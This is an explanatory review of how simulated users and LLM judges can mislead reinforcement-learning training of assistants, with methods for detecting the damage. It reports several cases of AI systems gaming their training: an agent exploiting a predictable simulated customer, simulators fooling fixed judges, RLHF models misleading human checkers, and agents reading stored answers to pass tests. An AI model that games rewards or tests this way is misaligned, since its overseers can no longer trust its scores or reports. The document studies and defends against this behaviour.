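Suppose each turn has a 3% chance of drifting too far from human conversation for the reward model's scores to be reliable. If a conversation that drifts never returns, 86% of conversations will still have reliable scores after 5 turns, 54% after 20 and 22% after 50. The average 20-turn conversation will then contain about 5.2 turns with unreliable scores. If each turn instead carried a 3% risk regardless of what happened earlier, the average would be 0.6.

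Most real conversations probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall depends heavily on the user. If an assistant starts answering the wrong question, a person will usually say so, which brings the conversation back on topic. A simulated user that goes along with everything won't make that correction, so the conversation can keep drifting.

### How simulated users differ from people

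Developers usually simulate a user by telling an assistant model to act like one. But assistant models have been trained to be patient, clear and complete, and people asking for help are often none of these.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but here people also played the part, across 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike in style than the people. They gave all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers.

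Zhou and colleagues compared the habits of people and simulators using an overlap score, which is twice the smaller frequency divided by the sum of the two. If people showed frustration in 10% of conversations and a simulator did so in 2%, the score would be 33 out of 100. On communication style, separate groups of people scored 87 on average, while the 16 simulators in the main comparison scored between 22 and 61. On an overall index that also covered task success and ratings of the agent, people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulators also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating how human it seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

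The real gap may be larger than these figures suggest, because the people were paid volunteers acting out written instructions. Someone whose flight has really been cancelled is likely to be less orderly.

Records of ordinary chatbot use show similar differences. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, broke users' requests into pieces of information and tracked when each appeared. Real users gave 56% of the information in their first message, while two assistant models prompted to play the user gave 70% to 77%. Real users also wrote about 34 words per piece of information, compared with 77 to 190 for the models. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and again found a large gap, including behaviour the simulators had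 made up.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better user simulator. Naous and colleagues reported this in 2025, and Zhou and colleagues found much the same, except for OpenAI's GPT models.

### Learning to suit the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much these differences matter for training. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users. One user was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to role-play. Another was the same model after supervised fine-tuning on the human turns in WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Everything else, including the judges, stayed the same.

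The researchers then paired each assistant with users it had not trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other data, used only in tests | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

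Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with that user, but by only 12 in tests with the fine-tuned one. A developer who tested with the role-playing user alone would have thought the two trained assistants were equally good.

Suh and colleagues had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time. For the assistant trained with the role-playing user, the figure was 50.6%, which is no better than chance.

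The experiment also gives some direct evidence of compounding. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to one trained with a role-playing user that opened each conversation with a real person's message. When the fine-tuned user tested the two assistants, the gap between them widened as conversations grew longer. When the role-playing user tested them, the gap stayed about the same, because that user's polite, orderly follow-ups were no harder at turn five than at turn one.

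### The LOGIGEN experiment

An assistant can also learn to exploit a particular simulator. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to carry out customers' requests by changing records in a database. The reward depends on how close the database comes to the correct final state, so an agent cannot earn it just by sounding helpful.

In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The customer's sampling temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its replies highly predictable, and 1.0 in the other. Reward rose faster and further with the predictable customer.

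The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent trained at temperature 0.1 kept its high scores throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 still simulated the customer. When GPT-4.1 simulated the customer instead, its score on retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook that of the agent trained at 0.1.

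Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They attribute it to the agent finding phrases that reliably drew extra hints or favourable answers from the predictable customer. For example, the agent might have learned that one question always made DeepSeek-V3.2 recite its whole list of instructions. Such a trick works less reliably on a customer that varies its answers.

The higher training reward alone would be weak evidence for this, because a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The agent's later decline with GPT-4.1 is much better evidence, because its scores with the other customer held up. The curves don't show which phrases the agent relied on, though. Both customers in the test were also language models, so how either agent would have done with people is unknown.

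### Training a more human simulator

If prompted models imitate users poorly, a developer can train a better user simulator. But the training needs a score for how human the simulator sounds, and the simulator can learn to exploit that score too.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next turn in everyday conversations. Another copy of the original model compared each attempt with what the person had actually said, and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. The reward rose steadily to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering.

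The model meanwhile became worse at predicting people. The average log-probability it gave to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning. It wrote very long turns, repeated recent lines word for word, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, and sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these behaviors but led to others. In a blind comparison of 100 replies per model, two annotators preferred the untrained model's replies to the real ones 36.5% of the time, but never preferred the judge-trained models' replies.

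Fine-tuning directly on the human replies worked far better, raising the log-probability to −1.72 and the win rate to 47%. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the researchers could not afford to train with it.

Gul and colleagues replaced the judge with a discriminator, a small classifier that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. To build UserLM-2.0, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on messages from WildChat users. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fooling the discriminator, conveying the whole request, and ending the conversation at the right time.

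When they trained the discriminator only once, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. So they retrained it every 25 steps on real conversations and an equal mix of the simulator's latest and earlier ones. In the table, a conversation passes if it fools at least one of three detectors. The strict detector was trained specifically to catch that simulator, and its score is the average probability, in percent, it assigns to a conversation being real. A conversation is valid if it passes, conveys at least 80% of the request, and meets basic standards of quality and completeness.

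| Training | Conversations that pass | Strict detector's score | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 27.8% |
| No reward for sounding human | 42.0% | 6.6 | 20.7% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 | 10.5% |
| Discriminator trained once | 11.3% | 0.8 | 7.8% |
| Discriminator retrained (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 80.2% |

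Using a fixed discriminator to reward naturalness gave worse results than giving no naturalness reward. Retraining the discriminator prevented most of that damage. UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations more than three times as often as the best earlier simulator, whose rate was 14.1%.

But most of the improvement over fine-tuning alone came from following the request more completely and ending properly. The pass rate hardly rose, and the strict detector's score fell from 25.3 to 9.4, so reinforcement learning left the simulator with habits that a specialised detector could spot. An assistant trained against UserLM-2.0 might spot them too, but Gul and colleagues evaluated the simulator, not assistants trained with it.

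Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a much larger judge. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a 397-billion-parameter model a user's past messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score *s* from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated message is). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

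Any score of 5 or more therefore earns the same reward, about 0.67. The researchers added this cap after early runs in which the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than real humans did.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message. In chats, people picked the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator trained only by fine-tuning. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. This is good evidence that the improvement was not limited to the judge's ratings.

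Still, a perfect imitation would win half the time. The chat simulator's rate of 57%, with a margin of error of 5 points, suggests that it had learned how people expect a human to sound, which differs slightly from how this user wrote. The test also covered only one message at a time, so a simulator could pass it at every turn and still be too consistent or too patient over a whole conversation.

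### When copies of a model talk to each other

Conversations between models can drift even if nobody trains on them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that when two copies of Claude talked with little or no instruction, nearly every conversation turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or almost blank messages. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Claude to do this. In tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations still reached this state within 50 turns.

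When the same model plays both user and assistant, each copy tends to accept and build on what the other has just written, whereas a human would probably change the subject. A slight shared leaning towards warmth or philosophy can therefore grow with every exchange.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, looked for similar patterns on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and began drafting doctrine. Another agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeating the same irrelevant compliment about software architecture several times in a row. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common such exchanges are. Some of the agents may also have been following their owners' instructions, since Moltbook was not sealed off from people.

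*The Devil Behind Moltbook* also argues mathematically that a closed group of agents must become less safe. It soundly proves that agents that learn only from one another cannot gain information about human values, but they could still keep all the information they started with. To conclude that safety declines, the paper further assumes that some kinds of safe reply become too rare for the agents to learn from. Safe behaviour would then be lost by chance, as other rare content is.

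The paper measured two small systems built on Qwen3-8B over 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions for another, and reinforcement learning updated both. The average harmfulness of the system's answers to jailbreak attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. This system's resistance to attacks declined more slowly than the first's, but its truthfulness declined faster. The paper had no comparison group that received outside data, so isolation may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task could by itself have weakened the first system's safety training.

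The Claude conversations involved no training, and nobody has reported fine-tuning a model on them, so they don't show what happens to a model trained on such transcripts. But they show that long, unguided conversations between copies can end in nearly the same way, which means a dataset of them would contain far less variety than its size suggests. Supervised fine-tuning on that dataset would presumably make the shared ending more likely.

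Developers can avoid much of this risk by keeping conversations short and giving them a purpose. Ulmer and colleagues, for instance, gave their client and agent a fixed workflow to follow. Developers can also start from the first few turns of a real conversation and let the models write only the next few, which gives small departures less time to compound.

### How well the safeguards work

Making simulated users more varied is the simplest safeguard, and the LOGIGEN result supports it. But a higher temperature mostly changes a simulator's phrasing. The simulated user may still be just as patient and still tell the agent everything at once. Suh and colleagues gave the role-playing user random traits, such as impatience, along with real opening messages. On WildBench, a set of tasks from real chatbot users, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 61% of the time, compared with 55% after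 training with the plain role-playing user and 68% after training with the fine-tuned user.

Larger simulators helped only after fine-tuning on human messages. A fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75%, while a role-playing simulator of the same size brought no clear gain. Improving a simulator's fluency therefore seems to be the wrong goal. WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuned simulators' training data, which may exaggerate their advantage, but the study with 283 people also found an advantage.

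Exposing a policy to difficult users does not guarantee that it learns to handle them. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated users who leave things out by replacing random sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with complete replies completed 85.5% of booking tasks when replies were complete, but only 74.6% when each sentence had a 40% chance of being replaced. Training the agent with the same gaps raised the lower figure only to 74.8%. Neither mixing complete and incomplete users nor telling the agent to ask more questions reliably helped.

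Ordinary reinforcement learning gave every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question earned as much reward as a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues had the agent note before each action what the task required and what was still missing. They then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. Together with a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand, this raised success with users whose messages were incomplete to 81.5%. Varied users may therefore help only if the training method gives more credit to the turns that handle the variety well. Here too, all the users were simulated, and "[inaudible]" marked where information was missing, whereas a forgetful customer would give no such signal.

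Retraining a discriminator works better than leaving it fixed, for the same reason that fresh labels help a reward model. The discriminator needs a supply of real conversations, and it can penalise only the differences it detects. Gul and colleagues' strict detector is a useful template for a final check because it learned to recognise one simulator after that simulator had finished training and could no longer adapt.

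Checking real outcomes, such as whether the right refund appears in the database, protects against an agent that only sounds successful. The LOGIGEN experiment showed that it does not protect against an agent that gets the right outcome by exploiting how one simulator answers. It also leaves out much of what users care about, such as whether the agent asked for the order number four times before issuing the correct refund. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's database check was largely unrelated to people's ratings of the agent.

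Tests with real people give the best evidence that an assistant has improved for people, but they are also the most expensive. In the study by Suh and colleagues, at least 90 participants and 450 choices for each pair of assistants gave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 58% preference but not a 52% one. Halving the margin would take about four times as many choices, so a developer can't run such a test after every change.

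It is cheaper to test each version with several simulators not used in training, including at least one fine-tuned on human messages, and to run human tests only on the versions that do well. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, testing the weaker assistant with a fine-tuned simulated user it hadn't trained with would have revealed its weakness before any participant used it. Conversations from the human tests can then help update the simulator, because people may write differently to an assistant that behaves differently. The fine-tuned user in that experiment had learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

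## How can a developer notice the damage in time?

Between tests with people, a developer monitors metrics that a program can compute. The training reward is the easiest of these to obtain, but the least useful for detecting that training has gone wrong.

### Why the reward looks fine

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an LLM judge's score as the sum of three parts:

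$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the gold reward, *B* is what the reply gains from the judge's biases, such as a preference for length, and ε is random noise. If the average score rises from 6 to 7, quality may have risen by a point, or it may have fallen by half a point while the replies gained 1.5 points by growing longer. Scoring more replies reduces the noise but not the bias, so the developer needs a second measurement whose errors differ from the judge's.

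The reward also doesn't reveal a loss of variety, because a judge scores one reply at a time and variety can only be measured across many replies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how a policy can collapse onto a few good answers while its reward improves, its KL divergence levels off and every answer scores well.

Each independent check catches some failures and misses others:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
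|---|---|---|
| Blind human comparisons | Reward hacking that readers can see, such as padding | Errors that readers can't spot, rare tics, loss of variety |
| Held-out answer key | Convincing wrong answers | Tone, tact and anything else without a definite answer |
| Diversity measures | Replies that become alike | Varied but wrong replies, and often the loss of rare content |
| KL divergence | Movement away from the reference model or from human text | Whether the movement is good or bad, and small changes in rare words |
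| Entropy | Replies that become predictable | One idea in many wordings |
| Word-level audit | Verbal tics | Habits that no particular word marks |

### People and answer keys

Human comparisons work only if people can tell which reply is better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave participants three to ten minutes to check each answer to a reading question or programming task. After RLHF, the models were no better at either task, but the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

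An answer key avoids this problem, as Zhou's hidden key did in the self-play experiments, but only if the model can't access it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents for contract review and similar work. Another model, the optimiser, kept rewriting the agents' instructions to raise their scores. Some agents found stored answers in their working environment and passed 100% of the tests, although their true pass rate was 68%. Keys can also contain mistakes, and one wrong label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that the agent's answer would match the label.

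Wahi's system raises an alarm whenever the score rises on training cases but not on held-out cases. A developer can apply the same rule to a policy in training, but small test sets make it unreliable. Several of Wahi's test sets had only 17 cases, so a single changed answer moved the score by 6 percentage points. Another of Wahi's checks, which needs fewer cases, plants a few cases that no honest agent could pass, so a pass is evidence of cheating.

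### Measuring variety

The oldest measures count words. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) defines distinct-*n* as the number of different *n*-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number. If a model writes "Sorry for your loss", "Sorry for your trouble" and "Sorry for your wait", the replies contain nine two-word sequences, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.56. Longer replies score lower because they repeat common words more often, so some researchers instead divide by the number of different sequences they expect in a text of that length.

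Self-BLEU measures how much a model's replies overlap. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation score for how many of a text's word sequences also appear in reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other replies as the references, so a high score means little variety. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting Self-BLEU along with the repetition of long sequences and how far a file-compression program can shrink the replies, because the three measure mostly different things.

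All of these measures depend on wording. To measure how much replies differ in meaning, researchers use a model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then average the distances between pairs of embeddings. The Vendi score uses the similarities between embeddings to calculate an effective number of different replies. For 16 replies, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.

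*PLDiv* (2026) notes that word-based scores track differences in form better than differences in meaning. The two diverged especially widely for the stories in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, where post-training raised variety of wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but reduced the average distance in meaning from 0.54 to 0.20. A set of sixteen stories was as varied as about seven unrelated stories before post-training, and as fewer than three afterwards. An LLM judge still preferred the new stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who checked only quality and vocabulary would have seen both improve.

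The same study also measured variety among correct answers alone, since losing wrong answers is harmless. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing errors.

Averages can also miss the loss of rare outputs. Suppose a customer-service model ends each reply with one of 110 closings. Ten are common, each appearing in 9.9% of replies, and a hundred are rare, each appearing in 0.01%. The probability that two random replies end differently is 0.902. If every rare closing disappears and the common ones rise to 10% each, that probability only falls to 0.900, even though the model has lost 100 of its 110 closings. The loss is easier to detect by counting the different closings in a sample of 1,000 replies, which would fall from about 20 to 10.

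*Position* makes the same distinction for error, noting that a model's average error can stay stable while its error on rare cases grows. Perplexity can even improve as text becomes more repetitive. *GRAFT* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one word after another. As the number of steps rose from 16 to 64, repetition of four-word sequences increased twelvefold, yet perplexity under GPT-2 improved from 44.5 to 19.0. GPT-2 gives rare words low probabilities, so text that avoids them can get a better perplexity score. *GRAFT* also found that changing only the sampling rule moved GPT-2's own use of rare words from none to 1.27 times the human rate. Comparisons between versions of a model therefore need identical sampling settings.

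Counting repeated sequences did not detect some of the collapses that Li and colleagues found in preference training. One model kept making superficial changes to its text while putting most of its probability on a single kind of continuation. Another broke down only after the visible answer had ended.

### KL divergence and entropy

KL divergence combines every change in a model's output distribution into one number, so it can hide a small but annoying one. If a word goes from appearing in 1 in 1,000 replies to 2.75 in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 0.001 nats per reply. A reinforcement learning run can move a policy by tens or hundreds of nats, so a developer looking only at the total would not notice the overused word.

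Entropy is the average unpredictability of the model's output, and a sharp fall is a good early sign that the policy is settling on a few replies. Entropy also falls when the model learns the right answer to a question it used to guess at, so it is most informative on open-ended prompts. Calculating it directly requires the model's probabilities. *No Model Required* tested whether the phrase-repetition measure from its filtering experiment, which needs only the text, could serve instead. Over rounds of self-training, this measure and one based on model probabilities moved in the same direction on 30 of 39 topics, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The phrase-repetition measure is therefore useful for spotting a trend across many documents, but the correlation is too weak for judging a single document.

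### How many replies are enough?

With 400 human comparisons, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 5 percentage points either way. A new version that wins 53% of the time may therefore be no better than the old one.

Rare habits need much more text. Suppose a word appears in 1 reply in 1,000, and in the next version it appears in 2.75 in 1,000, the same proportional increase that OpenAI's word audit found for "goblin". The number of replies needed from each version is approximately

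$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The answer is roughly 9,600 replies per version, of which about 10 from the old version and 26 from the new one would contain the word. People who read 400 of the new replies would see it about once. If the word started at 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 96,000 replies per version.

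This assumes that the developer already suspects the word. A program can compare every word instead, but testing 10,000 words at the 5% level produces about 500 false alarms. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm at 5% requires a stricter threshold, and the developer then needs about 36,000 replies per version. That is practical because a program does the counting and people check only the words it flags.

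Showing that something has disappeared takes fewer replies. If the old version used a phrase once in 1,000 replies and the new version still does, there is only a 5% chance that 3,000 replies from the new version would all lack it.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A developer can also look for trouble before training starts. LLM judges accept certain kinds of bad reply, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which kind a policy would exploit first in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Training can reinforce a bad reply only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they measured how often the untrained policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They then multiplied the two rates by the number of replies per training step. This product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded replies per step.

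Suppose each step uses 256 replies. The policy writes one kind of bad reply 4% of the time, and the judge accepts 30% of those, for an exposure of about 3.1 accepted bad replies per step. It writes another kind 0.3% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of those, for an exposure of about 0.65. The policy will probably exploit the first kind, even though the judge is far worse at rejecting the second.

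The researchers tested this in 36 training runs on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 known kinds of bad reply. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind of bad reply with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's own rate identified it in 2.

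Exposure also distinguished the kinds that a policy exploited from those it did not. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited kind, the exploited kind had the higher exposure 97% of the time and the higher acceptance rate 94% of the time. Most of the information about whether a weakness is dangerous therefore comes from the judge, while the policy's habits help determine which weakness the policy exploits first. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. Of two related judges, the one with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93% accuracy was exploited in only one.

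Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. The predictions were right in all six runs with only two kinds of bad reply, and in three of the four where one kind was blocked by rule. Blocking the kind that had dominated earlier delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy began exploiting another. Fixing the judge's worst weakness may therefore gain very little time.

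The main limitation is that the researchers planted the bad replies. The original policy almost never wrote them (19 times in 174,760 replies), so the researchers added examples to its fine-tuning data. Three runs without those examples produced no exploitation. The method also covers only the kinds of reply that the developer thought to test, and it predicts only which kind takes over first. In several runs, another kind that the judge accepted more often replaced it later. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the policy seldom earned a reward legitimately and a wrongly accepted reply therefore scored higher than most others, so those are the prompts to audit first.

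### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Developers usually choose a judge or reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of replies with known rankings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that a more accurate judge is not always more useful in training. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each reply against a list of criteria. The judge gave each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10.

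Ratings produced a better model than true-or-false criteria in 10 of 16 comparisons, though they were not consistently more accurate. With the larger judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons despite being less accurate in every setting. This is probably because ratings separate replies that would tie under true-or-false criteria. The training method compares eight replies to the same question and uses only the differences in their rewards. Three equally weighted true-or-false criteria allow only four possible scores, so many replies tie.

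The overall result is weak, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time. The result for the larger judge is stronger, and other studies support it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy against two judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved and the other collapsed.

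Lai and colleagues attribute this to judges that choose the right reply for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge picks the sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained by that judge will learn to use bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of the worse judge's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the other. Across the judges they tested, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance, while a score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. They tested only a handful of judges and had trained several of them to give sound reasons, so the near-perfect correlation may not hold more widely.

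A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it picks the best of several replies better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' benchmark scores and their success at picking the best of 16 ready-made replies. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones, but models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score. Its smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, raised scores mainly by making replies longer.

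A high score can also depend on superficial features of the benchmark. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues noticed that correct mathematics answers in the original RewardBench always had one format and wrong answers another. When they swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A developer can run this kind of test with little effort by rewording held-out pairs without changing which reply is better.

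*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why a judge's accuracy predicts so little about training results. Benchmarks count every wrong ranking equally, but an error on a reply that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. An error can even help if it gives a low score to a mediocre reply that the policy would otherwise have settled on. The guarantee that errors on rare replies have little effect weakens exponentially as training goes on, so it doesn't rule out failures that appear after long optimisation. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of training results, but sometimes still a poor one. A short trial run with each candidate judge, checked by people or against an answer key, is therefore better evidence than a small lead on a benchmark.

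### Confidence as a sign of a model's own text

Some damage starts when a model's own text gets into a training set without a label. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave clearly higher probabilities to the words of its own text than to those of text it had not seen. The model showed no such difference before fine-tuning.

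They used this to slow collapse without having to identify any particular text. Their training loss excludes every token the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so the model learns only from less predictable ones. In each of six stages, they had the model rewrite all the earlier data and added one new batch of human text. With the ordinary loss, accuracy on questions about the repeatedly rewritten text fell below 75% between the first and second generation. With the new loss, it took about 2.3 times as long to fall that far. The benefit on broader tests was modest. After five rounds of synthetic data, the average score with the new loss was 55.5% instead of 52.9% for Llama, and 50.8% instead of 50.0% for a small Gemma model.

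High confidence is a much less reliable sign that a single reply is synthetic. A model may also assign high probability to human text that is conventional or that was in its training data. Its confidence may not rise at all for text that came from another model or was sampled at a high temperature.

The error rates also matter more when synthetic text is rare. Suppose the model wrote 5,000 of 100,000 replies, and a confidence test flags 80% of those and 10% of the human replies. It would flag 4,000 synthetic replies and 9,500 human ones. A developer who deleted everything flagged would mostly delete human replies, and those would be the most conventional ones. The test is more useful for comparing whole batches, for example to find a supplier whose supposedly human conversations are unusually predictable to the model.
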